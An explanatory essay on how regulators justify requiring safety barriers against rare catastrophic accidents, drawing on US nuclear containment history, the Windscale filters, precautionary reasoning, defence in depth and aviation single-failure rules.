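# How Regulators Justify Mandatory Safety Barriers Before Accidents Occur

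## What a safety barrier is and what a regulator must show before requiring one

A safety barrier is a built feature of a hazardous installation that prevents an accident or limits the harm from one. Most nuclear power reactors stand inside containment buildings, airliners carry duplicate hydraulic systems, and laboratories that study dangerous viruses filter the air they let out. Government agencies require features like these and refuse an operating licence to any owner who leaves one out. Some of the rules followed well-known accidents, but many others guard against accidents that had never happened when the agency wrote the rule, or had happened too rarely for anyone to calculate a rate from the record.

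Regulators can base ordinary safety rules on experience. Enough people fall off ladders each year that an agency can count the falls and see whether a new ladder design reduces them. But the worse an accident is, the rarer it must be for society to accept the technology that can cause it, so regulators have less experience to justify guarding against the worst accidents.

A clean record proves little about how likely a rare accident is. Suppose a hundred plants each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would kill ten thousand people. Across all the plants, the accident happens on average once in ten thousand years. Now suppose the plants have run for fifty years, or 5,000 plant-years, without one. If accidents strike at random at a rate r per plant-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−5000r), which drops to 5% only when r reaches about 0.0006. So the fifty-year record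 rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 1,700 per plant per year. The true rate could still be hundreds of times worse than one in a million, and a regulator who waits for more data to settle the question may be waiting until the accident happens.

American regulators were in this position in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), forerunner of today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was responsible for both licensing and promoting civilian reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that the AEC had little operating experience. It did not know for certain how radiation changes reactor materials, how well steel lasts under stress inside a reactor, or what would limit people's exposure in a large accident. It judged applications case by case and issued construction permits before it had settled every safety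 question. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired its panel of outside reactor experts, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment", which left open what the judgment should rest on.

### Hazards, risks and barriers

A hazard is anything with the capacity to do harm, such as a pan of hot oil in a kitchen or a tank of chlorine at a waterworks. Risk also depends on how often the harm is expected to occur and how bad it would be. The same pan of oil is a bigger risk on the front of the stove with a toddler in the room than on the back with a cook beside it, and the same tank of chlorine is a bigger risk in a town than in a desert. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1999), a white paper that set the agency's vocabulary, divides risk into what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. The traditional formula multiplies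 likelihood by consequences, so an accident that kills one person every hundred years carries the same risk as one that kills ten thousand every million years, 0.01 deaths a year, although only the smaller accident is likely to appear in the records.

The surest way to deal with a hazard is to eliminate it, which engineers call inherent safety. For example, a plant with nothing combustible in it cannot burn, whatever else goes wrong. But eliminating every hazard appears to be impossible in a power reactor of practical size, according to *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Safety barriers guard against the hazards that remain.

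An engineered safety barrier is a built feature, such as a stair gate or a switch that stops a factory press whenever its guard is open. Procedures, promises, spoken instructions and warning notices are not engineered barriers. The IAEA's 2022 safety glossary uses "barrier" more narrowly, for a physical obstruction that stops or slows the movement of people, radioactive material or something like fire, or that shields against radiation. The wider sense also includes equipment such as a backup pump, which prevents accidents without obstructing anything.

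Containment is a barrier that keeps a hazardous substance or system from escaping after other protections fail. A tray under a leaky washing machine catches the water, and the gastight building around a reactor holds in radioactive gas and dust.

Redundancy means having more than one system able to do the same safety job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Two smoke alarms on a landing are redundant, and so are two diesel generators at a chemical works when either can run the emergency pumps alone. The second adds very little if both are likely to fail together, as when the alarms come from one faulty batch or the generators share a basement that floods. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the usual remedy is diversity, which means using systems that do the same job but differ in design. A household might fit one alarm that detects smoke and another that detects heat.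 The IAEA gives the industrial example of a safety system that trips on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit.

The last distinction is between passive and active barriers. A raised doorstep is passive because it keeps floodwater out of a house without anyone's help. A cellar pump is active because it needs electricity and a switch that detects the water. In industry, the concrete wall around an oil tank is passive, and the fire pump beside it is active.

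The distinction between passive and active systems is not sharp. A system needs a trigger to move from its normal state to its safety state, power to make the change, and a means of continuing to operate afterwards. The IAEA calls a system passive if it supplies all three itself. Its strictest category excludes moving parts, moving fluid and signals, while its loosest allows a battery, or a valve that opens once, after which natural circulation takes over. WENRA (2018), the association of western European nuclear regulators, called this definition "quite flexible" and noted that designers apply the label to everything from static walls to complex systems that may need an electronic signal to start.

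A passive barrier can fail, although the word "passive" suggests otherwise. The passive design removes some causes of failure, such as a power cut or an operator who does nothing, but the barrier can still crack, corrode or be sabotaged. A regulator who requires one therefore needs evidence that it will hold.

### How a reactor releases radioactivity

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but they cannot stop the decay. Although this decay heat fades with time, a large reactor initially produces enough of it to melt the fuel, so the fuel needs cooling long after shutdown.

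Between the fission products and the public stand four barriers, which the European Nuclear Society's *Safety barriers* lists from the inside out:

1. The fuel itself, usually ceramic pellets, which holds most of the fission products where they form.
2. The cladding, a sealed metal tube around the pellets.
3. The coolant boundary, meaning the thick steel pressure vessel and the pipework that carries the cooling water.
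4. The containment, a gastight structure around all of this.

Engineers call the general strategy of successive layers defence in depth.

Many of the accidents that most concern regulators begin with a loss of cooling, when a pipe breaks and the water escapes or the pumps lose power. The remaining water boils away until the fuel is surrounded by steam. The NRC white paper places core damage at about this point, when the core is uncovered and water is not about to cover it again. The cladding overheats and bursts, and in most reactors the hot metal reacts with the steam, which adds heat and produces hydrogen, an explosive gas. The fuel then melts, and it can slump to the bottom of the pressure vessel and melt through the steel. Meanwhile, steam and hydrogen raise the pressure in the containment. If the containment cracks, or if an open pipe bypasses it, radioactive material reaches the air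 outside. An accident can also develop faster if the chain reaction runs out of control, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986.

Counting four barriers can be misleading because a single loss of cooling can threaten all of them in turn. The decay heat that melts the fuel also bursts the cladding, can breach the vessel and raises the pressure on the containment.

Regulators sort these events by severity. A design-basis accident is one that regulations require a plant to be built to withstand. Nobody expects it to happen in the plant's lifetime, and if it does, some fuel damage is acceptable as long as off-site harm stays within set limits. A severe accident goes beyond that. *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history the NRC published in 2025, describes it as a very infrequent event that results from multiple failures, changes the shape of the core and releases large amounts of radioactive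 material from it. In the worst cases, the core melts and the containment fails.

### Three questions

A regulator who wants to require a barrier must show that the hazard is real, that the barrier works, and that it is worth its cost. People who argue about safety rules often switch between these claims, even though evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

To show that a hazard is real, a regulator must show that the accident is physically possible and have some idea of how severe and how likely it would be. The regulator may be able to estimate the severity long before the likelihood, or the reverse. In 1957 the AEC published upper estimates of the harm from a major reactor accident. According to the NRC history, nobody could yet calculate the probability of such an accident, though experts agreed that it was exceedingly low.

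A safety barrier must work under the conditions of an accident, which may be very different from those of normal operation. The AEC's siting rules of 1962 assumed that the containment building would hold even in a serious accident. By the middle of the decade, utilities were proposing much larger reactors, and the AEC's expert panel began to worry that if the emergency cooling failed, a melting core could breach the containment, so that the barrier would fail in the accident where it was most needed.

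The question of cost depends on both of the others. In the simplest version, the yearly benefit of a barrier is

benefit = f × H × e

where f is the yearly frequency of the accident without the barrier, H is the harm it would do and e is the share of that harm that the barrier prevents. Take an illustrative accident with a frequency of one in ten thousand years and a harm of $10 billion, and a barrier that prevents 90% of it. The benefit is $900,000 a year. If the true frequency could be ten times higher or ten times lower, the benefit lies anywhere between $90,000 and $9 million, and a barrier that costs $1 million a year is either a bargain or a waste. For rare accidents an uncertainty of that size is nothing unusual.

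The law does not always require regulators to weigh cost in this way. US nuclear law requires a level of safety called adequate protection regardless of cost. The British ALARP duty requires owners to keep reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

### Prescribing a barrier or setting a target

A regulator can write a requirement as either prescriptive or performance-based. The NRC white paper defines a prescriptive requirement as one that specifies features or actions as the means to an objective, and a performance-based requirement as one that relies on outcomes that someone can measure or calculate. For example, a prescriptive rule could require a smoke alarm on every floor. A performance-based rule could require that everyone in the building have three minutes' warning of a fire, and let the owner decide how to provide it.

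An agency that requires a containment building has to satisfy itself that containment buildings work, while an agency that limits releases can leave the owner to prove that the chosen design meets the limit. Setting a limit suits an industry whose designs are still changing, but somebody must be able to check the owner's claim, and for a rare accident this can't be done simply by observing the plant.

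The NRC paper states that objective performance criteria may not be feasible for some applications. It also requires that missing a performance target not create an immediate safety concern by itself. A pump that fails its monthly test meets that condition because staff can repair it before it is needed, but a containment whose weakness first appears during a meltdown does not. This is a strong reason to prescribe the last barrier against a catastrophe, or at least to tie any performance target to something inspectors can measure beforehand, such as how much air leaks from the building under test pressure. In practice, regulators combine prescriptive and performance-based rules, and the NRC still keeps many prescriptive rules in force while it develops performance-based ones.

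### Evidence in place of an accident record

Most of the NRC's rules were written before 1975, when the probabilities of reactor accidents were first estimated systematically. According to the NRC paper, the rules were based mostly on experience, testing programmes and expert judgment, with allowance for engineering margins and layered protection. This traditional approach, according to the same paper, explicitly addresses what can go wrong and what would follow, but leaves likelihood implicit in the choice of accidents to analyse. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) makes likelihood explicit by using models of how systems fail to calculate how often accidents should occur, but its results depend on those models.

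| Kind of evidence | Is the hazard real? | Does the barrier work? | Is it worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case analysis | Shows how bad the accident could be, but not how likely it is | Shows what the barrier would have to withstand | No, because it gives no frequency |
| Engineering rules | No; they take it for granted that parts fail | In part: they guard against foreseen failures, such as the loss of one component | No |
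| Tests | In part: they can show that a damaging process occurs | Yes, under the conditions of the test | No |
| Accidents and near misses | Yes, after the event | Yes, for the barriers that the event put under strain | In part: repeated events give a rough frequency |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Estimates how likely each accident is, within the limits of the model | Estimates how often the barrier would fail | Yes, once analysts add the costs and put a value on the harm |

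## Worst-case analysis: requiring containment with no accident on record

The first protection against a reactor accident was empty land. The US government's early reactors had no containment buildings, and in 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee to advise on their hazards. With no accidents to learn from, the committee had to imagine one. It supposed that half of a reactor's fission products escaped in a cloud, allowed for the weather and for the time it takes to evacuate people, and worked out the distance at which a person would receive 300 roentgens, a dose that makes most people seriously ill and kills some of them. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, date the resulting rule of thumb to 1948, although it usually goes by the number of a 1950 report, WASH-3:

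R = 0.01 × √P

In the formula R = 0.01√P, P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts and R is the radius, in miles, of the area that the operator must control. For a 10-megawatt reactor, the radius is one mile. A large modern power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat (3,000 megawatts), so its radius is about 17 miles.

A circle of that size covers about 940 square miles, one and a half times the area of Greater London. The area is proportional to the power, at about 200 acres per megawatt, so a large reactor saves no land per unit of electricity. Outside the circle, the committee wanted a "hazard area" where people could live, but with no large towns or important industry.

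Utilities wanted to build close to the cities that would buy the electricity, because long transmission lines are expensive. In the early 1950s the AEC was also moving its own reactors closer to people. General Electric designed a submarine reactor for a site at West Milton, New York, within thirty miles of Schenectady, Troy and Albany, and enclosed it in a large steel shell. Soon afterwards a research reactor near Chicago got a gastight concrete building. After that, nearly every power reactor designed in the United States had a containment, except a few experimental ones at remote sites and some gas-cooled ones.

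Designers adopted containment before the AEC had written any rule about it, but the AEC made it a condition for approving reactors near populated areas. Commissioner Willard Libby told a senator in 1956 that the AEC would accept a reactor near a dense population if its containment would let no "significant amount" of radioactive material escape, and that a remote site could likewise make up for a weaker building. In 1958, when a rural cooperative wanted to build a reactor near the small town of Elk River, Minnesota, the AEC's staff advised that only a completely airtight containment would make the site acceptable.

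### The maximum credible accident

Before the AEC could accept a containment building in place of seventeen miles of land, it had to decide what accident the building must withstand. Mazuzan and Walker recount that the regulators settled on the "maximum credible accident", which they eventually defined as the most hazardous release that could follow from a single equipment failure or operating error. This was a middle ground between two positions the regulators thought unrealistic: planning for the worst accident anyone could conceive of, which would have allowed only sites hundreds of miles from a town, and trusting engineers to build safeguards against even that accident, which would have allowed any site, including the middle of a city.

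For a water-cooled reactor, regulators chose the complete rupture of a large pipe as the worst case. The cooling water flashes to steam and escapes, the fuel melts, and some of the fission products enter the containment's air. By this point, the cladding and the coolant boundary have both failed. The regulators were very pessimistic about the fuel and the pipes, but they optimistically assumed that the containment would stay intact.

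The AEC's panel of outside experts, by now called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, was using the idea before anyone had defined it so carefully. In November 1957 it gave an interim opinion on the containment for the Dresden plant in Illinois. McCullough (1957), in *Dresden Nuclear Power Station*, told the AEC's chairman that the vessel would contain "the maximum credible accident postulated by the applicant". The applicant, a utility, had therefore chosen the accident its building had to survive. The committee thought it "reasonable" that nothing worse might happen, but gave no probability.

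At Elk River, the applicant's calculation assumed that the whole core melted and that all the radioactive iodine entered the containment, which then leaked at its design rate. A person standing at the site boundary for eight hours would receive a dose of 4,800 rems to the thyroid, where iodine collects. Clifford Beck, head of the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, said any dose above 200 rems would concern him. The committee still accepted the site, with conditions on the building's leak rate and the acquisition of more land. When the committee reviewed its methods that autumn, one member remarked that it had never discussed how probable such an accident was.

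### A catastrophe without a probability

By then the AEC had published its own worst-case study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), better known as WASH-740. It considered a reactor of 500 megawatts thermal, a sixth of the size of a large one today. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, the imagined reactor stood thirty miles upwind of a major city. The worst accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage in 1957 dollars. It could contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, nearly the size of California.

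According to the NRC history, the analysts reached these upper bounds by choosing pessimistic values for many of the factors. Without a probability, though, the figures could support almost any conclusion about safety barriers. A $7 billion accident costs an average of $700,000 a year if it happens once in ten thousand years, which would pay for a substantial barrier, but only $7,000 a year if it happens once in a million years, which would scarcely pay one inspector. Nobody published a systematic estimate of the odds until WASH-1400 in 1975.

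Meanwhile, as reactors grew larger, so did the harm an accident could cause. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the results of a 1965 update at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The AEC did not publish the update at the time. Drafts of the update assumed that the containment had failed because of some mishap, such as an open door.

### Turning an imagined accident into a rule

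Beck wanted written siting rules, and in 1959 he proposed a quarter of a mile of controlled land around reactors below 100 megawatts thermal and up to three-quarters of a mile around larger ones. The old formula would have required more than three miles at 100 megawatts, but industry objected even to the new distances. Philip Sporn, a utility executive, argued that any standard, however cautious, would be hard to change later. The AEC withdrew the proposal.

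Beck's next version calculated the distances from the accident itself:

1. The core melts. All of the noble gases (such as krypton and xenon), 50% of the halogens (the chemical family that includes iodine) and 1% of the solids enter the containment. Together these make up about 16% of the fission products.
2. The containment holds, and leaks 0.1% of its contents per day.
3. The wind carries the leak to the people nearby, while the material still inside the building irradiates those closest to it.
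4. Nobody may live inside the distance at which a person would receive, within two hours, 25 rems to the whole body or 300 rems to the thyroid. Beyond that comes a zone that people could leave in an emergency, whose outer edge is where a person would receive the same doses over the whole accident. A town of more than 25,000 people must be at least a third farther away again.

The whole-body limit was about a twelfth of the dose that the 1948 formula had allowed at the boundary, yet the distances were much shorter. A building that leaks 0.1% a day releases about one part in 12,000 of the airborne material in two hours, whereas all of it could escape without the building. This reduction made the shorter distances possible, and it depended entirely on step 2.

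Other numbers in the calculation were open to doubt. The AEC's director of biology and medicine told the advisory committee that no emergency figure for the thyroid was generally accepted, so the 300-rem limit was arbitrary. A scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued for 150 rem. The committee complained that no experiment could prove the figures and worried that the public would take them as certain. Beck admitted that they were arbitrary, but he thought publishing arbitrary numbers was better than relying on private judgments. He predicted that applicants would do research to "beat the system" by showing that their reactors would release less.

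In 1962 the AEC issued the criteria as guides and moved the sample calculation into a separate technical paper, TID-14844. The paper assumed an instantaneous release into the containment, with the same 100%, 50% and 1% fractions. Regulators then applied these fractions well beyond siting, so manufacturers had to build for an accident that nobody had seen. According to the NRC history, regulators used the fractions to set permissible leak rates, to specify the sprays that wash fission products out of the containment air, and to decide how much radiation the safety equipment must survive.

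Beck's group added the extra distance from large towns partly because a worse accident, in which the containment failed, remained theoretically possible.

### The Ergen report

The possibility that a molten core could breach containment became less theoretical as reactors grew. By 1966 utilities were applying to build units like Indian Point II, north of New York City, which at 916 megawatts electrical would be three times the size of the existing reactor there. A larger core gives off more decay heat, and the vendors had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how a molten core might get out. It could melt through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, a sequence engineers called the China syndrome because the fuel would move down into the earth, as if toward China. It could also fall into water and cause a steam explosion,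 or give off substances that cause a chemical explosion.

The advisory committee drafted a letter asking for research into designs that could survive a meltdown even if the emergency cooling failed. The commissioners feared that the public would misunderstand the letter and asked the committee to hold it back. Instead, they offered a task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutions that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the committee that a group with this membership might write a report that was "too optimistic".

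The report, published in October 1967, expressed confidence in emergency cooling, based largely on small laboratory experiments. But it described existing knowledge as "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the containment would hold if the cooling failed and much of the core melted. The molten fuel might get through the containment in a few hours to a few days.

The possibility that a molten core could break the containment undermined the reasoning behind the 1962 rule. Suppose, for illustration, that emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times that a plant needs it and that the containment fails once in 100. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 times. But if the loss of cooling produces a molten core that breaks the containment, the public is exposed once in 1,000 times. The containment still protected people against lesser accidents, but it could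 no longer make up for a cooling failure that led to a meltdown. The AEC therefore shifted its attention to preventing meltdowns and made experiments on emergency cooling the centre of its safety research.

The committee found the mistake without waiting for a meltdown, through further worst-case analysis that asked what a bigger core would do to the same kind of building. The method had gone wrong in 1962 because the regulators applied it to the earlier barriers but not to the last one.

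### The Windscale filters

In Britain, an accident had already tested chimney filters that John Cockcroft, the physicist who directed the country's atomic research establishment, had demanded for the two Windscale reactors. The reactors, in north-west England, made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Fans blew air through their cores and out of tall chimneys, so anything released from the fuel could escape into the atmosphere. Cockcroft demanded the filters while the chimneys were under construction, having heard in the United States that radioactive particles had been found around an air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge. The lower parts of the chimneys were already standing, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, at considerable expense, and people on the project called them Cockcroft's Folly.

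In October 1957, less than a month before the advisory committee's letter on Dresden, one of the Windscale reactors caught fire. People stopped mocking its filters as a folly after they trapped much of the radioactive dust in the smoke.

The filters probably prevented much worse contamination of the countryside, but no one can say with confidence exactly what share of the radioactivity they stopped. A popular figure is that they caught 95% of the dust. Even if that is right, the share of radioactivity they stopped could be lower, because they were made to catch particles and much of the iodine passed through as vapour. The authorities had to ban milk from farms over some 200 square miles. Estimates of what escaped rely on reconstructions, and later researchers have revised the early ones upwards.

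Cockcroft based his case for filters on a report of particles at another site and on the lack of any barrier between the fuel and the open air. He had no record of reactor fires to cite. He was worried about particles from damaged fuel, but the filters turned out to help in a fire as well.

### The argument for precaution, premise by premise

The case for containment in the 1950s belongs to a family of arguments that philosophers and lawyers call precautionary. Biologists reasoned in a similar way about recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The AEC never set its case out formally, but it can be reconstructed like this:

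1. A reactor holds enough radioactive material to cause a catastrophe if a large part of it escapes.
2. There is a physically possible way for it to escape.
3. Nobody can show that this is too unlikely to matter.
4. A barrier would prevent most of the harm.
5. The barrier costs little compared with the harm and brings no comparable danger of its own.
6. When a catastrophe is possible and its probability is unknown, a regulator should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

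Therefore the regulator should require the barrier.

WASH-740 supports the first premise. The broken-pipe scenario supports the second, since pipes do break and fuel is known to heat up without cooling. The third was clearly true in 1957, when American power reactors had barely begun to run. Ergen's task force found that the fourth was the weak point. The fifth was easier to accept because a utility that didn't pay for a containment building would have had to pay for land and transmission lines instead.

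The sixth premise is the philosophical one, which decision theorists call the maximin rule. It is much stronger than it looks because it ignores how likely the accident is. Suppose, for illustration, that a $50 million building would reduce the damage from WASH-740's $7 billion accident to $100 million. A regulator following maximin would require the building whether the chance of the accident was one in ten or one in a trillion. A regulator who compares average costs would require it only if the chance of the accident over the plant's life were above about 0.7%, or about one in 5,500 per year for a plant that runs for forty years.

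Another problem with maximin is that it favors building no reactor at all, since that option has the least bad worst outcome. The AEC was never going to accept that conclusion, because its governing law directed it to encourage nuclear power. It could therefore use the rule only after deciding that there would be reactors.

A regulator can reach the same answer without these problems from a weaker premise, that not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. The regulator should then require a barrier if it would be worth having at accident rates that the evidence cannot rule out. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed on a similar principle for the environment, that lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the example, ruling out a rate of one accident per 5,500 plant-years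 at 95% confidence would take about 16,500 plant-years without an accident. The AEC could have justified the building on this basis in 1957 without claiming to know the true rate.

### Does "credible" hide a probability?

The AEC's experts had to judge some accidents much less likely than others to identify the maximum credible accident, even though the concept was supposed to let regulators avoid estimating probabilities. They didn't state how unlikely an accident had to be to count as incredible, or how they knew that it was. In 1963 they considered the rupture of a reactor's steel pressure vessel incredible, so designers provided no protection against it. By 1965 members of the advisory committee were discussing whether the top of the vessel could fly off and smash through the containment. Reactors had become larger, and some tests suggested that vessel steel could break suddenly under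 certain conditions. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made the vessels, replied that the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero".

Defenders of the concept can say that it replaced an argument about likelihood with something outsiders can check. Any engineer can look for the single failure that would cause the worst release and point out one the applicant missed. This is an advantage over "competent judgment". But the concept still depends on probability, because considering only one failure makes sense only if two together are far rarer, and containment failure might not be rare after a loss of cooling. The best response is to state this assumption openly so that people can challenge it.

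### Where does it stop?

Manufacturers had a different complaint. Walker reports that when the advisory committee brought up ruptured vessels, one industry representative wondered whether the committee was "just thinking up things to protect against", and where that would end. It is always possible to imagine another failure in the sequence, and no building can withstand them all.

A regulator can limit the list of accidents it considers by insisting on a physical mechanism for each. The committee asked whether radiation makes a reactor vessel's steel brittle, whether cracks would grow in thicker walls, and whether anyone could inspect the vessel once it was in service. These questions could be answered, and the answers led the AEC to tighten its criteria for manufacture and inspection. By 1968 the committee was satisfied that vessels had become much more reliable. It never required existing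 designs to survive a complete rupture, but it continued to want more protection for reactors near cities, where the same failure would hurt more people.

The number of possible accidents also matters less for containment than for most other safeguards. A device that prevents a particular pipe from breaking is useful only against that break, whereas a containment works against any accident that releases radioactive material inside it, unless the accident also breaches the building. The regulator therefore only has to anticipate what could breach it. There are fewer such threats, though the AEC did not include a molten core among them until 1966.

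### Precautions with risks of their own

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the most general attack on precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids serious risks forbids every option, including the precaution itself. People think the principle guides them only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, a country that refuses to build reactors because they might melt down may burn coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year.

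A safety device can also cause the accident it is meant to control. The Fermi reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, contained pieces of zirconium designed to separate and disperse the fuel if it melted. In October 1966, two of these pieces came loose and blocked coolant, partly melting two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies. Emergency cooling raised a similar worry, since a flood of cold water might crack the hot steel of a pressure vessel.

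These cases are a good reason to examine the fifth premise separately for each barrier. The premise is well supported for containment. The shell stands outside the reactor, so it cannot block a coolant channel. Its main danger would be indirect, if it made nuclear power so expensive that utilities went back to coal. In 1955, according to Walker and Wellock, Libby worried that the benefits of atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". But by 1966, when containment had been standard for a decade, American utilities were ordering reactors in unprecedented numbers.

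Sunstein himself made an exception for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is extremely bad and nobody can assign it a probability, he accepted that regulators may give special weight to avoiding it, as long as they also count the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates.

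## Engineering rules: layers, redundancy and independence

Worst-case analysis justifies a barrier by describing an accident. Engineers can also justify one on the principle that anything they build may fail, so the plant must be designed so that no single failure can hurt the public. A regulator who accepts this principle can require a second cooling pump without knowing how often the first one breaks down.

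Defense in depth came from armies, which learned to slow an attacker with several defensive lines instead of relying on a single strong one. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, give a ship as an engineering example. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much effort goes into making that engine reliable. Losing all power is less likely still if some of the engines are diesel and others run on nuclear steam.

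### Layers of defence

The AEC was already promising "multiple lines of defense" in WASH-740 in 1957. In *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*, the NRC traces the idea from there to a statement that Clifford Beck gave Congress in 1967, in which he described three lines. Good design, construction and operation make accidents rare. Safety systems such as emergency cooling stop a mishap from growing into a major accident, and the containment limits what escapes if they fail. The international version has five levels:

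1. Prevent failures and abnormal operation.
2. Detect failures and bring abnormal operation back under control.
3. Control accidents within the design basis.
4. Control severe accidents, by stopping them from getting worse and limiting what they release.
5. Limit the harm to people from a large release, for example by evacuating them.

Unlike a second cooling pump, which does the same job as the first, each new level does a different job that is needed only when the previous level has failed. A regulator can therefore justify each level by assuming that the one before it didn't work, and can stop at the fifth because after that the harm has already happened. But that assumption doesn't show that the next level will hold, as Ergen's task force found when it considered a molten core inside a containment building.

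In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission wrote containment into its regulations. Criterion 16 of its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires "an essentially leaktight barrier against the uncontrolled release of radioactivity", which must hold for as long as the postulated accident requires. The rule applies regardless of how likely the accident is, so a reactor whose core would melt once in a thousand years and one whose core would melt once in ten million both need the barrier.

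Rules like this are hard to transfer to a new technology because regulators wrote them for a particular kind of machine. The AEC wrote its criteria for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already approved. NRC analysts concluded in 2002 that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other types of reactor. Some designers of these other types now propose replacing the single leaktight building with "functional containment", a set of barriers that together limit the release of radioactive material.

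### The single-failure criterion

The same regulations contain the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still work after any one component fails. Engineers apply it on paper by assuming that an accident has begun, disabling one component at a time, and checking whether the rest of the system can still perform its function. The AEC counted several failures from a single occurrence as one failure, so two pumps powered by the same cable don't meet the criterion, because a break in the cable stops both.

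The criterion does not account for how reliable the components are. Suppose one design has two pumps that each fail one time in ten, independently, and another has a single pump that fails one time in 10,000. The two pumps fail together one time in 100, so the first design is a hundred times more likely to fail, but only the two-pump design meets the criterion.

A defender of the criterion can reply that nobody knows for sure how often the excellent pump fails. The figure of one in 10,000 might be extrapolated from a few hundred tests, and if it is wrong, the plant has nothing else to cool the fuel. This seems to me a good reason to refuse to rely on one excellent pump, but not a reason to accept two poor ones.

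 The criterion needs a reliability requirement beside it.

The AEC knew that its criterion was incomplete. It had not decided when designers must assume that a passive part of a fluid system, such as a pipe or a tank, has failed, or what to do about common-cause failures ("systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements"). More than fifty years later, the regulation still lists both questions as unresolved.

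### No single failure, however improbable

Aviation regulators combine a limit on probability with a rule against single points of failure. In a 1988 circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told manufacturers to assume that any single element of a system could fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the aircraft could still land safely. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) gave the current regulation, 14 CFR 25.1309, its present form. Under this regulation, a catastrophic failure, meaning one that kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

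The FAA considers a failure "extremely improbable" if it is expected about once per billion flight hours or less. If 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and the chance of even one failure at that rate is about 9%. A manufacturer that could prove a part was this reliable would still have to provide for its failure.

The FAA accidentally dropped the ban on catastrophic single failures from the general rule in 1970, but the industry kept following it until the agency restored the wording in 2024. The guidance for the new rule counts as a single failure any set of failures "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". This is stricter than the AEC's definition, which requires somebody to identify the one occurrence that causes several failures, because the FAA treats the failures as one until the manufacturer shows that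 they are independent.

The main change in 2024 concerned latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. If one of two locks on an engine's thrust reverser breaks without warning, the aircraft may make many flights with only the other lock in place. A latent failure combined with an active one caused the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004, after which the FAA required a third lock on the reverser. Manufacturers must now add protection against such pairs wherever practical. Where it isn't, the probability of the latent failure must be at most 1 in 1,000, and the probability of the failure that would then destroy the aircraft must be at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The product of these limits, 1 in 100 million, is ten times too high for a catastrophic failure, so the manufacturer has to do better on at least one of them.

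Regulators use design rules for some failures because this kind of calculation doesn't work for them. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that a jammed flight control was extremely improbable, so the FAA now makes them assume that the jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land, unless the jam occurs just before touchdown. The agency also doesn't apply its general probability rule to some cabin equipment, including emergency lighting. It explains in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probability, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

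The ban on single failures has exceptions. The FAA covers burst engine rotors, which can throw metal through almost any part of an aircraft, under separate rules. In 1989 the fan disc of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, where more than a hundred people died.

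### What are the layers for?

Nuclear regulators had to think harder about the purpose of layers once risk calculations suggested that some requirements did little for safety. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". One example was reluctance to set new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes because the tubes were part of the barriers. An attached paper by three committee members and a senior fellow described two views of what the layers are for.

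On the structuralist view, layers are a requirement in themselves. The designer keeps asking what would happen if a barrier failed, and adds protection accordingly. Regulators must also keep a balance between preventing accidents and limiting their harm. A plant must therefore have a containment and an emergency plan, whatever the calculated chance of needing them.

On the rationalist view, layers compensate for what a risk calculation gets wrong or leaves out. The regulator sets a numerical target, and analysts calculate whether the plant meets it and then examine how uncertain the result is. The more uncertain it is, the more layers the plant needs. The committee admitted that, if the analysis were good enough, a reactor could conceivably meet the target for large early releases without a containment.

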